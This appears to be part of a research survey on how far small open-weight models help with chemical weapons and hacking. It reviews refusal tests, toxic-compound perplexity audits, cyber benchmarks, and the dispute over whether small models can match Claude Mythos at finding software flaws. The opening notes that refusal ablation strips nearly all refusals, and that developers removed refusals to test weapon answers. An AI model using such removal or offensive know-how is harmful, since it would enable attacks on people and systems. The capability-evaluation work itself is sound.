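The study also reports that models have weaker safeguards in chemistry than in biology, but only one of its two refusal tests supports this. On SciKnowEval's harmful questions, Qwen2.5 32B refused 2% in chemistry and 38% in biology. On SOSBench, it refused 52% in chemistry and 33% in biology, and most of the models followed the same pattern. The difference hardly matters for open-weight models, since refusal ablation removes nearly all refusals in both subjects.

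*Apertus 1.5* came closest to checking whether answers would be usable. Its developers removed the refusals from their own models and read the responses to requests about making weapons at home. The instructions looked realistic, but none of those examined was sufficient for home assembly or added anything to what is on the web. The developers attribute the lack of detail to a fault they call "concept collapse", and they judged the models safe to release. This check is more direct than a multiple-choice score, but it rests on the developers' reading of selected cases, and another evaluator couldn't reproduce it or compare the result with another model's.

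### Do models know toxic compounds better?

*Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* (Creo and Correa, NeurIPS 2025) measured how familiar twelve open-weight models were with 2,000 chemical structures, half toxic and half non-toxic. It used perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to a piece of text.

A molecule's structure can be written as a line of characters. Ethanol, for example, is CCO in a common notation. The model reads the line token by token and gives each token a probability before seeing it. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

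perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a structure probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean that it predicted every token with certainty.

All twelve models had lower perplexity on the toxic compounds. Creo and Correa call this a systemic vulnerability embedded in the models' core knowledge. They suggest that it may stem from patterns in the training data and may help models with tasks involving hazardous materials.

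The training data could explain the whole effect. People write more about compounds that harm health, in safety sheets, regulations, court cases and medical studies. Authorities can also label a compound as hazardous only after someone has studied it, and people study the compounds they use most. A model trained on ordinary text would then be more familiar with toxic structures, even without any particular bias towards dangerous compounds.

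*ChEmREF* (2025), which tested whether models could help emergency crews at chemical accidents, supports this reading. Models converted correctly between different ways of writing a chemical 90.9% of the time for hazardous materials and 77.7% of the time for a sample of 100 other chemicals. The researchers describe the hazardous materials as the more common of the two groups. Neither study compared toxic and non-toxic compounds that appear equally often in the training text, which would settle the question. That comparison is possible for models whose developers publish their training data, such as OLMo 2.

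Agreement among twelve models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their developers train on much of the same web text. With 2,000 compounds, even a small difference in perplexity can be statistically significant.

The audit's definition of "toxic" is also a problem. Creo and Correa used the international "Health Hazard" label (GHS08), which mainly marks long-term dangers such as cancer and organ damage. Benzene, a common industrial chemical, carries it. Immediately lethal poisons have a different label, the skull and crossbones, so the audit's toxic group consists mostly of workplace hazards, not potential weapons.

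Even a model that knew weapons-related structures unusually well would not necessarily know how to make the compounds, because predicting the characters of a structure is like spelling a word correctly. The audit therefore gives evidence about what models have read, but it is very weak evidence of chemical weapons capability.

### What the public tests leave out

WMDP's chemistry questions touch on most stages of a chemical attack, including obtaining materials, synthesis and deployment. But they are multiple-choice questions that test separate facts about each stage. No public test measures practical ability at any of these stages.

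The published assessments of open models include no chemical equivalent of the tests used in biology, such as SecureBio's virology test, BioLP-Bench and Reflection's trial with novices. There is no public measure of whether a model can find out why a chemical procedure failed, keep a long series of steps consistent, advise on handling dangerous materials or adapt a method to a different quantity. No published trial compares novices doing chemistry with and without a small open model.

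Meta's first scenario and OpenAI's High threshold depend on these abilities, since both concern people with limited training. A small model with a WMDP chemistry score of 65% might give such people real help or almost none. The gap matters more for reasoning models, because they might have improved most on tasks like working through an unfamiliar practical problem.

Developers could fill the gap by modeling tests on Meta's private biology tests, which use less harmful organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Chemists could write similar tests with harmless compounds, keep the questions private and publish the scores.

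## Hacking tests of small models, with and without security training

Hacking has several public tests of practical ability, whereas chemistry has none. Researchers have also trained small open models further on security material and published scores from before and after that training. Small models come fairly close to large ones in security knowledge but trail much further behind on tasks that require a series of actions.

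### Security knowledge

CyberPal 2.0 is a family of IBM models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, trained to help security teams investigate threats. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) gave them nine tests on subjects such as attackers' methods, types of software weakness and professional exam material. The table compares their average accuracy, in percent, with that of the original developers' finished models.

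| Starting model | Original developer's version | CyberPal 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 65.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.9 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 69.6 | 81.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.9 | 80.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.2 | – |

The smallest model was only nine points behind gpt-oss-120b without security training, though gpt-oss-120b has about 30 times as many parameters. The 8-billion-parameter version was six points ahead of gpt-oss-120b after security training.

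Four of the nine tests came from IBM's own earlier work. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 19 points on those four and by about 10 on the other five. IBM says it avoided training in offensive skills, so CyberPal's scores are not evidence of how well a small model could carry out attacks.

RedSage, an 8-billion-parameter model from Khalifa University and two European universities, had broader training that included offensive techniques and hacking tools. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Qwen3 8B, the model they started from, on nine tests that partly overlap with IBM's. RedSage averaged 81.3%, against 75.7% for Qwen3 8B, 82.3% for Qwen3 32B and 86.3% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5. Security training roughly halved Qwen3 8B's gap with GPT-5, from 10.6 points to 5.0.

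The gain from security training depends on the test. Foundation-Sec is Cisco's security-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. In the same comparison, its conversational version beat the original by 7 points on the nine tests but scored a point lower on 30,000 questions that the RedSage team wrote. Those questions favour RedSage because its developers built the test and part of the training data from the same sources, although they removed near-duplicates.

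### Writing one correct command

In October, *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower skill of operating hacking tools, as distinct from knowing what they do. Each of its 5,000 test questions describes a task in ordinary language, and the model must write one command for a tool in Kali Linux, an operating system that security professionals use. A program compares the answer with the correct command without running it, so nothing is attacked.

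The table gives the percentage of commands that were exactly right. In the last column, the models also had the official documentation for 20 tools, including the right one.

| Model | Parameters | No help | With documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 12.5 | 62.7 |
| Foundation-Sec 8B | 8 billion | 14.7 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 8 billion | 18.3 | 73.1 |
| RedSage 8B | 8 billion | 19.7 | 67.2 |
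| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 8 billion | 20.9 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 32 billion | 24.0 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 33.0 | 84.5 |

Foundation-Sec and RedSage each scored a point or two higher than the model it was trained from when working without help, but about six points lower when given documentation. Their training seems to have taught them a few more commands while making them slightly worse at following a manual. Their gains on knowledge tests therefore hardly carried over to using tools.

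Training on the task itself worked better. The KaliBench team trained RedSage on 3,504 further examples, which raised the share of commands it got exactly right without help from 19.7% to 32.2%, about level with DeepSeek-V3.2. On a more lenient measure that gives partial credit and averages all the test conditions, RedSage rose from 71.7 to 79.2, compared with 80.2 for DeepSeek-V3.2. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol was still far ahead, with 61.7% of commands exactly right without help.

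Access to documentation matters more than either kind of training. With it, Qwen3 8B scored within four points of a model 85 times its size. Anyone running a small model can give it the documentation, so its score without it understates how well it could operate tools in practice.

### Taking over a simulated network

*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Microsoft and the University of British Columbia, includes tasks that require many actions. In the network intrusion task, a model starts with control of one computer in a simulated network and has up to 100 steps to take over the rest. It can exploit a flaw on a computer it controls, attack another one, or log in with a password it has found. The task uses two networks, a regular chain of 12 computers and one with a less predictable layout.

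The remaining tasks test whether a model can answer questions about cyber threats, recognise malicious messages and websites, and find or repair flaws in code. The overall score is the average of all eight results.

| Model | Knowledge questions | Chain network | Irregular network | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random or copying baseline | 25.0 | 19.4 | 22.2 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.6 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 38.3 |
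| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.4 | 9.7 | 16.7 | 50.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (4B) | 71.0 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 | 23.6 | 16.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.8 | 77.8 | 44.4 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.6 | 100.0 | 33.3 | 71.8 |

Zhang and colleagues report network scores as a "winning rate", which is the share of computers the model controlled at the end, not the share of runs it won. Llama 3.2 1B's 8.3% means it controlled one computer in 12, the one it started with. It and Phi-3.5-mini generally captured no others, and a program that chose actions at random did better.

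Llama 3.1 70B scored 14 points higher overall than Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly three-quarters of that difference comes from the two networks, and less than a tenth from the knowledge questions. Phi-3.5-mini showed a similar gap between knowledge and network attacks. It had the best knowledge score of any open model in the study, including those with 70 billion parameters, but it could not take over a second computer in the chain.

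Size doesn't explain every result, since OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 and o1-preview took over only 16.7% of the chain network, less than Llama 3.1 8B. The small models also date from 2024, before most developers trained small models for long computer tasks.

### Capture-the-flag challenges before and after training

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues at Amazon and Monash University measured how much three Qwen3 models improved after further training on capture-the-flag challenges. They tested the models on 323 other challenges: 91 at high school level, 192 at university level and the 40 professional challenges in Cybench. The table gives the percentage solved on a single attempt, before and after training.

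| Model | High school | University | Cybench | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41.8 → 53.8 | 1.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 10.0 | 13.3 → 18.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.4 → 71.4 | 2.6 → 5.7 | 12.5 → 17.5 | 20.1 → 25.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.9 → 83.5 | 4.7 → 10.4 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 22.0 → 31.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.8 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 39.0 |

After training, the 32-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed DeepSeek-V3, an open model about 20 times its size, across the whole set of challenges. On Cybench, however, it solved 7 of 40 challenges and DeepSeek-V3 solved 11. Half of the 32 additional challenges it solved after training were at high school level. Training therefore closed most of the gap with DeepSeek-V3 on easy challenges, but much less of it on hard ones.

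Training raised the overall solve rate by about 40% in relative terms for the smallest model and 45% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. The largest model also gained more in absolute terms, which widened its lead over the other two. An earlier project led by Zhuo used far more training examples and brought the three models to 23.2%, 29.1% and 33.4%.

Small models could score higher than these figures. Scores were still rising roughly in line with the amount of training data when Zhuo and colleagues ran out of data. They also gave each model at most 40 turns per challenge, and an attacker running a model on a home computer could allow many more.

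The Cybench column is the least reliable. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model solved five challenges and the 32-billion-parameter model solved two, a difference probably due to chance. Meta's Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 challenges with ten attempts at each.

Small models from 2026 do much better without special training. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran 39 Cybench challenges three times per model, with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt. Zhipu's GLM 4.7 Flash solved 25.6% on average, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash solved 35.9%. The researchers don't give the models' sizes, but GLM 4.7 Flash has about 30 billion parameters, and Qwen 3.5 Flash is a hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B.

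Qwen3 32B had solved 5% a year earlier. Some of the rise probably comes from the more generous limits and different software, and newer models may have been trained on published solutions to these challenges. Even so, a sevenfold increase is hard to explain without real improvement. Scores on WMDP's cyber questions, which measure hazardous knowledge, barely changed between the same generations of Qwen models.

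The larger models have improved too. The 753-billion-parameter GLM 5.2 solved 73.5% of the challenges, and the best closed model solved more than 90%.

### Cisco's Antares models

In July 2026, Cisco announced Antares, a family of three models with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters that locate security flaws in code. In each test task, the model receives a general description of a type of weakness and read-only access to a software project that contains a flaw of that type. It can run up to 15 search or reading commands, and must then name the files that contain the flaw or report that it found none. The model does not have to show how someone could exploit the flaw.

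Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026), in *Antares*, the technical report from Cisco, give results for 500 such tasks in 290 real projects. They score each answer by combining precision (the share of named files that are right) with recall (the share of flawed files that the model named):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a project has two flawed files and a model names two files, one of them correct, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. A model that names no files scores zero.

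| Model | Parameters | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (two reasoning settings) | undisclosed | 0.221 and 0.229 |
| Antares-3B | 3 billion | 0.223 |
| Antares-1B | 1 billion | 0.209 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 0.186 |
| Antares-350M | 350 million | 0.135 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 0.101 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 0.070 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 0.069 |

The IBM models that Cisco started from scored close to zero, so nearly all of this ability came from training for the task. Cisco's models matched GPT-5.5 on average despite their small size. Size also didn't help much among models without security training, since gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b scored the same.

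Scores fell steeply as projects grew. Antares-1B scored 0.84 on the 20 projects with less than 100 kilobytes of code, because a few searches can cover nearly everything in a project that small. GPT-5.5 did better than Antares on projects above 10 megabytes, which made up almost half of the tasks. Every model also did badly when a flaw was spread over five or more files.

This result is useful for defenders, who can scan private code on their own machines for less than $0.002 a task. It is weak evidence about attacks. Every test project contains a flaw of the type the model is looking for, yet Antares-3B finds on average only about 22% of a project's flawed files. Vijay and colleagues didn't run the part of the benchmark that uses already repaired projects, so they didn't measure false alarms. An attacker would also need to confirm that the flaw is reachable, write a working exploit and get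 past any defences, and the test measures none of these abilities.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Cisco’s tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini* that Cisco held back Antares-3B and approves each request for access to the two smaller models because a tool that finds flaws can also help people exploit them. Withholding Antares-3B makes a modest difference at most, since Antares-1B scored almost as high.

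### Why size matters more for acting than for knowing

The tests explain part of the contrast. On CyberMetric, one of the knowledge tests IBM used, Qwen3 4B scored 87% and gpt-oss-120b 93%, so a larger model had little room to score higher. Lucky guesses also raise weak models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not on capture-the-flag challenges.

A more basic reason is that errors accumulate over long sequences of actions. If an attack needs 50 correct steps in a row, a model that gets 99% of steps right would finish about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), while one that gets 95% right would finish about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰).

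The published results fit this account. With documentation, Qwen3 8B scored four points lower than DeepSeek-V3.2 at writing single commands. It solved 13% of whole capture-the-flag challenges, while an earlier DeepSeek model solved 30%. The comparison is loose because the tests differ in more than length. The KaliBench team points out that full tasks also require planning and interpreting results.

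The calculation also leaves out that real attackers can recover from mistakes. If the 95% model corrected four out of five of its errors, its effective error rate would fall to 1% and it would finish as often as the better model. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that a larger budget helps on Cybench by allowing more exploration and more chances to recover from false starts. DeepSeek v4 Flash used an average of 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and solved 86% of the challenges. Cutting off its attempts at $0.80 instead of $2.10 would have reduced that to 76%.

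Persistence helps only if the model can tell that it has gone wrong. When the same model had to investigate an intrusion from security logs, a defensive task, doubling its budget added less than one point. Kassianik and colleagues didn't publish budget curves for the smallest models, so it is unclear whether extra time would help them as much as it helped DeepSeek v4 Flash.

Zhang and colleagues attribute some of their results to small models' difficulty with long text. Their evidence supports this for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, which did much worse on the knowledge questions when given the web pages behind them. But Llama 3.2 3B improved by 27 points with the pages, as much as far stronger models did, and still took almost nothing in the network task, so trouble with reading long text can't be the main reason it failed there. Asking the models to think step by step helped little,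 raising Llama 3.1 8B's average on the two networks from 20% to 22%.

Missing knowledge explains some failures on full challenges, but probably not most. Zhuo and colleagues gave models written accounts of how people had solved 150 of their 658 training challenges, with the answers removed. Qwen3 32B then solved 47 more challenges and Qwen3 14B solved 54 more, each equal to about a third of the number the accounts covered. If those 150 were of average difficulty, the models still failed about half of them even with the accounts.

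Lack of practice at taking actions is the best-supported explanation, because training on the task produced large gains in all three studies that tried it. A small model's score before such training is therefore a poor guide to what someone could get it to do. None of the three studies trained a general-purpose small model from 2026 on capture-the-flag challenges. If such training added as much to Qwen3.5 35B-A3B as it did to Qwen3 32B, the model would solve nearly half of Cybench, still far less than GLM 5.2 solves. The gain could be smaller because developers now give their models much of this practice before release.

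## Small open models given the software flaws that Claude Mythos found

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. Within days, the security company AISLE reported that small open-weight models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

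AISLE's best-known result covers only the task of recognizing flaws in code that someone had already picked out. But an attacker has to find a flaw, check that it is real and write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of it). If small models could do the same work as Mythos, restricting Mythos would achieve little, and the small models would be more dangerous than their scores on hacking challenges suggest.

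### How Mythos Preview found the flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's method. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. To spread out the search, they first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, then started separate copies of the model on the most promising files. Each copy read the code, hypothesized a flaw and ran the program to test for it. Another copy then judged whether the reported flaw was real and important.

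Two of the results became central to the dispute. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. Mythos Preview found it after several hours of scanning hundreds of files and wrote a working exploit, with no human help after the initial request. The other was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview found it over a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues describe the FreeBSD flaw as relatively simple and the OpenBSD one as quite subtle.

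Anthropic kept the restriction for about two months. In June it released a Mythos-class model to the public with safeguards against its use for hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

### AISLE's experiment

AISLE, which the AI developer Cohere has since bought, sells an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws, so it gains if customers believe they don't need Anthropic's model. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, cited AISLE's results when he called Mythos marketing hype. He is an adviser to AISLE, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a former penetration tester. Anthropic also had its own interests. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers.

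In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight models the single function containing the FreeBSD flaw, with some background on what the function does. Each model got one prompt asking for security vulnerabilities and had no tools. Fort then did the same with the OpenBSD flaw. Three of the eight models (gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B) have between 20 and 32 billion parameters.

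All eight models, including gpt-oss-20b, found the FreeBSD flaw, but their results on the OpenBSD flaw varied widely. The table gives AISLE's grades for the OpenBSD answers, and the last column shows results from a follow-up test on a repaired version of the FreeBSD function.

| Model | Parameters | OpenBSD flaw | False alarms on repaired FreeBSD code |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | C | 3 of 3 runs |
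| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | B+ | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | F | 1 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | A+ | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | B− | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | A− | 3 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | undisclosed | D | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | undisclosed | C+ | – |

Qwen3 32B labeled the OpenBSD code safe, and gpt-oss-20b missed every element of the flaw. Gemma 4 31B identified where the program would crash but not how an attacker could trigger the crash. AISLE counted all three answers as failures, although Gemma's received a B+. Only gpt-oss-120b fully explained the flaw, and it also proposed essentially the correct fix.

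The OpenBSD prompt included a hint about the kind of arithmetic problem to consider. Small models failed even with the hint, which is stronger evidence against them than a failure without it would have been. The hint also makes the success of gpt-oss-120b less impressive. Fort acknowledges that the scores are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, because the models were given the right function, often with hints.

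Small models can therefore recognise the FreeBSD flaw, but it is a common type of mistake that probably appears many times in their training data. Testing one flaw of each type can't show how often small models would recognise other flaws.

### False alarms

A model that called every function vulnerable would also have found the FreeBSD flaw. Shortly after AISLE published its results, a reader reported that gpt-oss-20b still flagged a vulnerability in the repaired code. Fort then ran six of the models three times on each version. They found the flaw in the original code in all 18 runs, but raised 12 false alarms in 18 runs on the repaired code. Gemma 4 31B also raised a false alarm in its only run on the repaired code.

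A false-alarm rate matters more when flaws are rare. Suppose that a model examines 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain real flaws. It finds all 10, but also raises a false alarm on two-thirds of the 9,990 sound functions, or 6,660 of them. The model's precision would then be:

precision = 10 / (10 + 6,660) ≈ 0.15%

Only one report in 667 would be real. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would need about 1,100 hours, or 28 working weeks, to check them all.

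However, one repaired function can't establish a general false-alarm rate. This one is harder to judge than most sound functions, because it still contains the copying step that made the original dangerous, and a model has to notice that the new check makes it safe. The two-thirds figure also averages models that behaved very differently, from gpt-oss-120b, which raised no false alarms, to gpt-oss-20b, which raised one every time.

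Even a much lower false-alarm rate would be a problem. If the model wrongly flagged only 1% of sound functions, it would produce 100 false alarms, and about one report in eleven would describe a real flaw. For half the reports to be real, the rate would have to be 0.1%.

Fort's other test of false alarms used a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but is harmless. Gpt-oss-20b judged it correctly, Qwen3 32B was right in three of four attempts, and Gemma 4 31B was wrong. Many larger closed models were also wrong, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the newer Claude Opus 4.6 was right. Fort concludes that small models can do better than large ones at basic security reasoning. The code comes from a well-known public benchmark that was probably in the models' training data, so the test is weak evidence about how model size affects this ability.

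### Searching whole files

Finding a flaw somewhere in a file, with no further guidance, is much harder than answering a question about one function. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test of five larger models, each run eight times on the whole files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. Semgrep, like AISLE, sells tools for finding flaws in code.

No model found either flaw reliably. In the FreeBSD file, only GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding, in two of eight runs. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that function in seven runs, but only after proposing a different flaw. DeepSeek R1, which had recognised the flaw in AISLE's test, never found it. In the OpenBSD file, the best of all 40 answers identified two of the three elements of the flaw.

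The models did better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function. On the FreeBSD function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 described part of the problem in all eight runs, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six. Even then, only a few answers on either flaw met Semgrep's standard for a complete explanation.

Semgrep's best argument against AISLE is that finding an already announced flaw means little unless the tester also counts false reports. But Semgrep tested none of AISLE's small models. Its results show that a plain prompt is a poor way to search a file for flaws even with the strongest models, and small models would probably do no better.

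David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested more flaws and got a similar result. They gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, along with tools for reading the code, and ran each model three times on each flaw. GPT-5.5 found the assigned flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude Opus model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none, although Kimi K2 proposed more candidate flaws than either of the others.

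In AISLE's test, Kimi K2 recognised the FreeBSD flaw and earned an A− on the OpenBSD one. When David and Gervais gave it whole files without hints, it missed both in all six attempts. Small models' performance may drop at least as much when nobody narrows the search for them.

### AISLE's pipeline

AISLE responded by building a system that narrows the search automatically. Fort's *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a free program that sends every file in a project through the same three steps. A model first writes a short security briefing on the file. It then looks for flaws using the briefing and some worked examples of common mistakes. Finally, it reviews each suspected flaw several times and can search the rest of the project for relevant code. A last call to a model settles doubtful cases. The models never run the software they examine.

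Fort tested six models on the whole FreeBSD file, three times before the repair and three times after. He also tested them on another FreeBSD flaw, about 26 years old, that the pipeline itself had discovered. The table shows how often five of the models were right.

| Model | Found the Mythos flaw | Raised no alarm about it after repair | Found the 26-year-old flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
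| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| gpt-5.4-nano (closed) | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Gpt-oss-20b raised a false alarm about the repaired function in every run of the earlier test, but raised none in the pipeline. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in two of eight runs with Semgrep's plain prompt and in all three runs with AISLE's pipeline. This comparison is rough because the two companies graded answers differently, but it is the best direct evidence that the system around a model greatly affects its performance.

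With only three runs per test, the scores are very imprecise. A model that was right half the time would get three out of three once in eight tries. The repaired-file column also does not count false reports about other parts of the file. The pipeline's instructions focus on memory errors, the kind of flaw in the FreeBSD file. Of 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in the encryption software OpenSSL, Fort found that the models reliably detected only a handful and missed some entirely.

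Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with gpt-5.4-nano. This is a small closed model from OpenAI, so the scan isn't a result for an open-weight model. Hundreds of findings passed the pipeline's checks. Fort's team ranked them by confidence and used coding assistants to review the top 30 to 40. Several were real, and a FreeBSD developer publicly confirmed one. All the work, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on six models, cost less than $100.

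This is good evidence that a cheap model can contribute to finding unknown flaws in important software. However, stronger tools and people did the final checking, and the whole-kernel scan does not show how many real flaws ranked lower on the list or were left off it.

### An independent rerun

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's pipeline with two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B, on the part of FreeBSD that contains the flaw Mythos found. That part has about 50 files and 20,000 lines of code. Clearbluejar sells a course on AI-assisted security research and favours the view that the system matters most, but published the code and results.

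Both models missed the flaw on the first run. Gemma described a safety check that the code doesn't contain and dismissed the problem. Gpt-oss-20b flagged the right code but judged the flaw real in only one of three reviews, so the pipeline dropped it. On repeated runs, Gemma caught the flaw all 17 times, including five when compressed to four bits. Gpt-oss-20b flagged the flaw and its finding passed review in 11 of 14 further attempts.

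Those runs show that a single attempt can be misleading. They also show that small models with the right system can find this flaw in a whole file, and that someone working at home could do it. However, the reruns concentrated on the file containing the flaw, and a person searching for unknown flaws would not know which file to focus on.

False reports were the larger problem. The pipeline reported 30 flaws with Gemma and 21 with gpt-oss-20b. Clearbluejar checked all 30 of the Gemma reports against the code and found one real defect (a precision of about 3%), which was unrelated to the flaw Mythos had found. The gpt-oss-20b results were similar.

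These models also produced many more reports per file than gpt-5.4-nano did in AISLE's scan of the kernel. They produced 21 and 30 reports from 50 files, while AISLE's scan produced hundreds from 35,000. Part of the difference may come from the choice of files, since code that handles network traffic contains more that looks dangerous.

Clearbluejar then added a step in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code. This cut Gemma's list from 30 to 5 and gpt-oss-20b's from 21 to 4. When given a correct report of the flaw Mythos found, the filter kept it in all five tests. The remaining reports still needed checking by hand, and clearbluejar tried the filter on only one part of one operating system.

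In a separate check, four of five small or borderline-small models, including gpt-oss-20b, distinguished the flawed code from the repaired code without hints. Gemma 4 31B raised a false alarm once, then cleared the repaired code in six further runs. The false alarms that gpt-oss-20b raised every time in AISLE's first test were therefore partly due to that test's prompt, since false-alarm rates depend on the set-up as well as the model.

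### Checking and exploiting

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 possible flaws that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software and rated high or critical in severity. About 91% were real, and 62% deserved a high or critical rating. These figures are not directly comparable with the 3% for Gemma, because they cover only the findings that Mythos rated most serious, but this difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

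Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes from the public evidence that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws is less certain. Companies found far more flaws after receiving it, but they also spent far more on the search. Epoch AI suggests that the model's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

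Those advantages come partly from the ability to write exploits. If a model can make a program fail in the way it predicted, the flaw is real. Nano-analyzer never runs the code, so its models can only reason about whether a flaw exists, and small models can produce confident arguments for flaws that don't. A simpler test, such as running the program to see whether it crashes, could remove many false alarms without a full exploit. Neither AISLE nor clearbluejar published results for small models with that kind of check.

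Fort gave seven models facts about FreeBSD's defences and asked how an attacker might proceed, but AISLE did not ask any model to write a working exploit. AISLE graded the small models' answers B or B+, although gpt-oss-20b's answer included parts of the system that don't exist. None of the seven found Mythos Preview's solution to the main practical obstacle. Some suggested other solutions, which Fort did not test. He acknowledges that the ability to devise such a step independently may be what distinguishes models like Mythos Preview.

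Tests that require a working exploit show a much larger gap, even between closed models. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 known flaws in ExploitGym within the time limit, while Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases, and no other model did so in any case in the standard set-up.

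Those results include no small open model. The nearest evidence is Code World Model's single success on Meta's 12 native code tasks. Small models have improved since then, but nothing published suggests that one could turn the FreeBSD flaw into a working attack.

### Does the system matter more than the model?

AISLE's best argument is that every serious search, including Anthropic's, narrows the code before a model studies it closely. Anthropic ranked files and gave each copy of Mythos Preview one to examine. By this reasoning, giving a model a single function imitates one stage of a working system. A cheap model can then be run on all the code, while an expensive one must be used selectively. The extra step that clearbluejar added also supports AISLE, because it improved the results without a change of model.

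The critics' best reply is that AISLE chose the function because it already knew where the flaw was, while Anthropic's ranking step ran without that information. A system that narrows the search without that knowledge must also reject a very large number of sound functions, the task on which small models have done worst. The penetration tester's review adds that AISLE's follow-up did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw, which is the harder of the two flaws.

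AISLE's strongest later evidence comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its developers had already checked with many AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it in May. According to Fort, AISLE then found six more in the repaired version. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE found another six in August, all of low severity, soon after curl's lead developer had written that Mythos and an OpenAI tool were reporting nothing new.

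The curl results are hard to dismiss because the developers who accepted the reports had no stake in AISLE's argument. They show that a specialised system can find flaws that a stronger competitor misses. But Fort does not say which models AISLE used, and the company has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so the results are evidence about systems rather than small models in particular.

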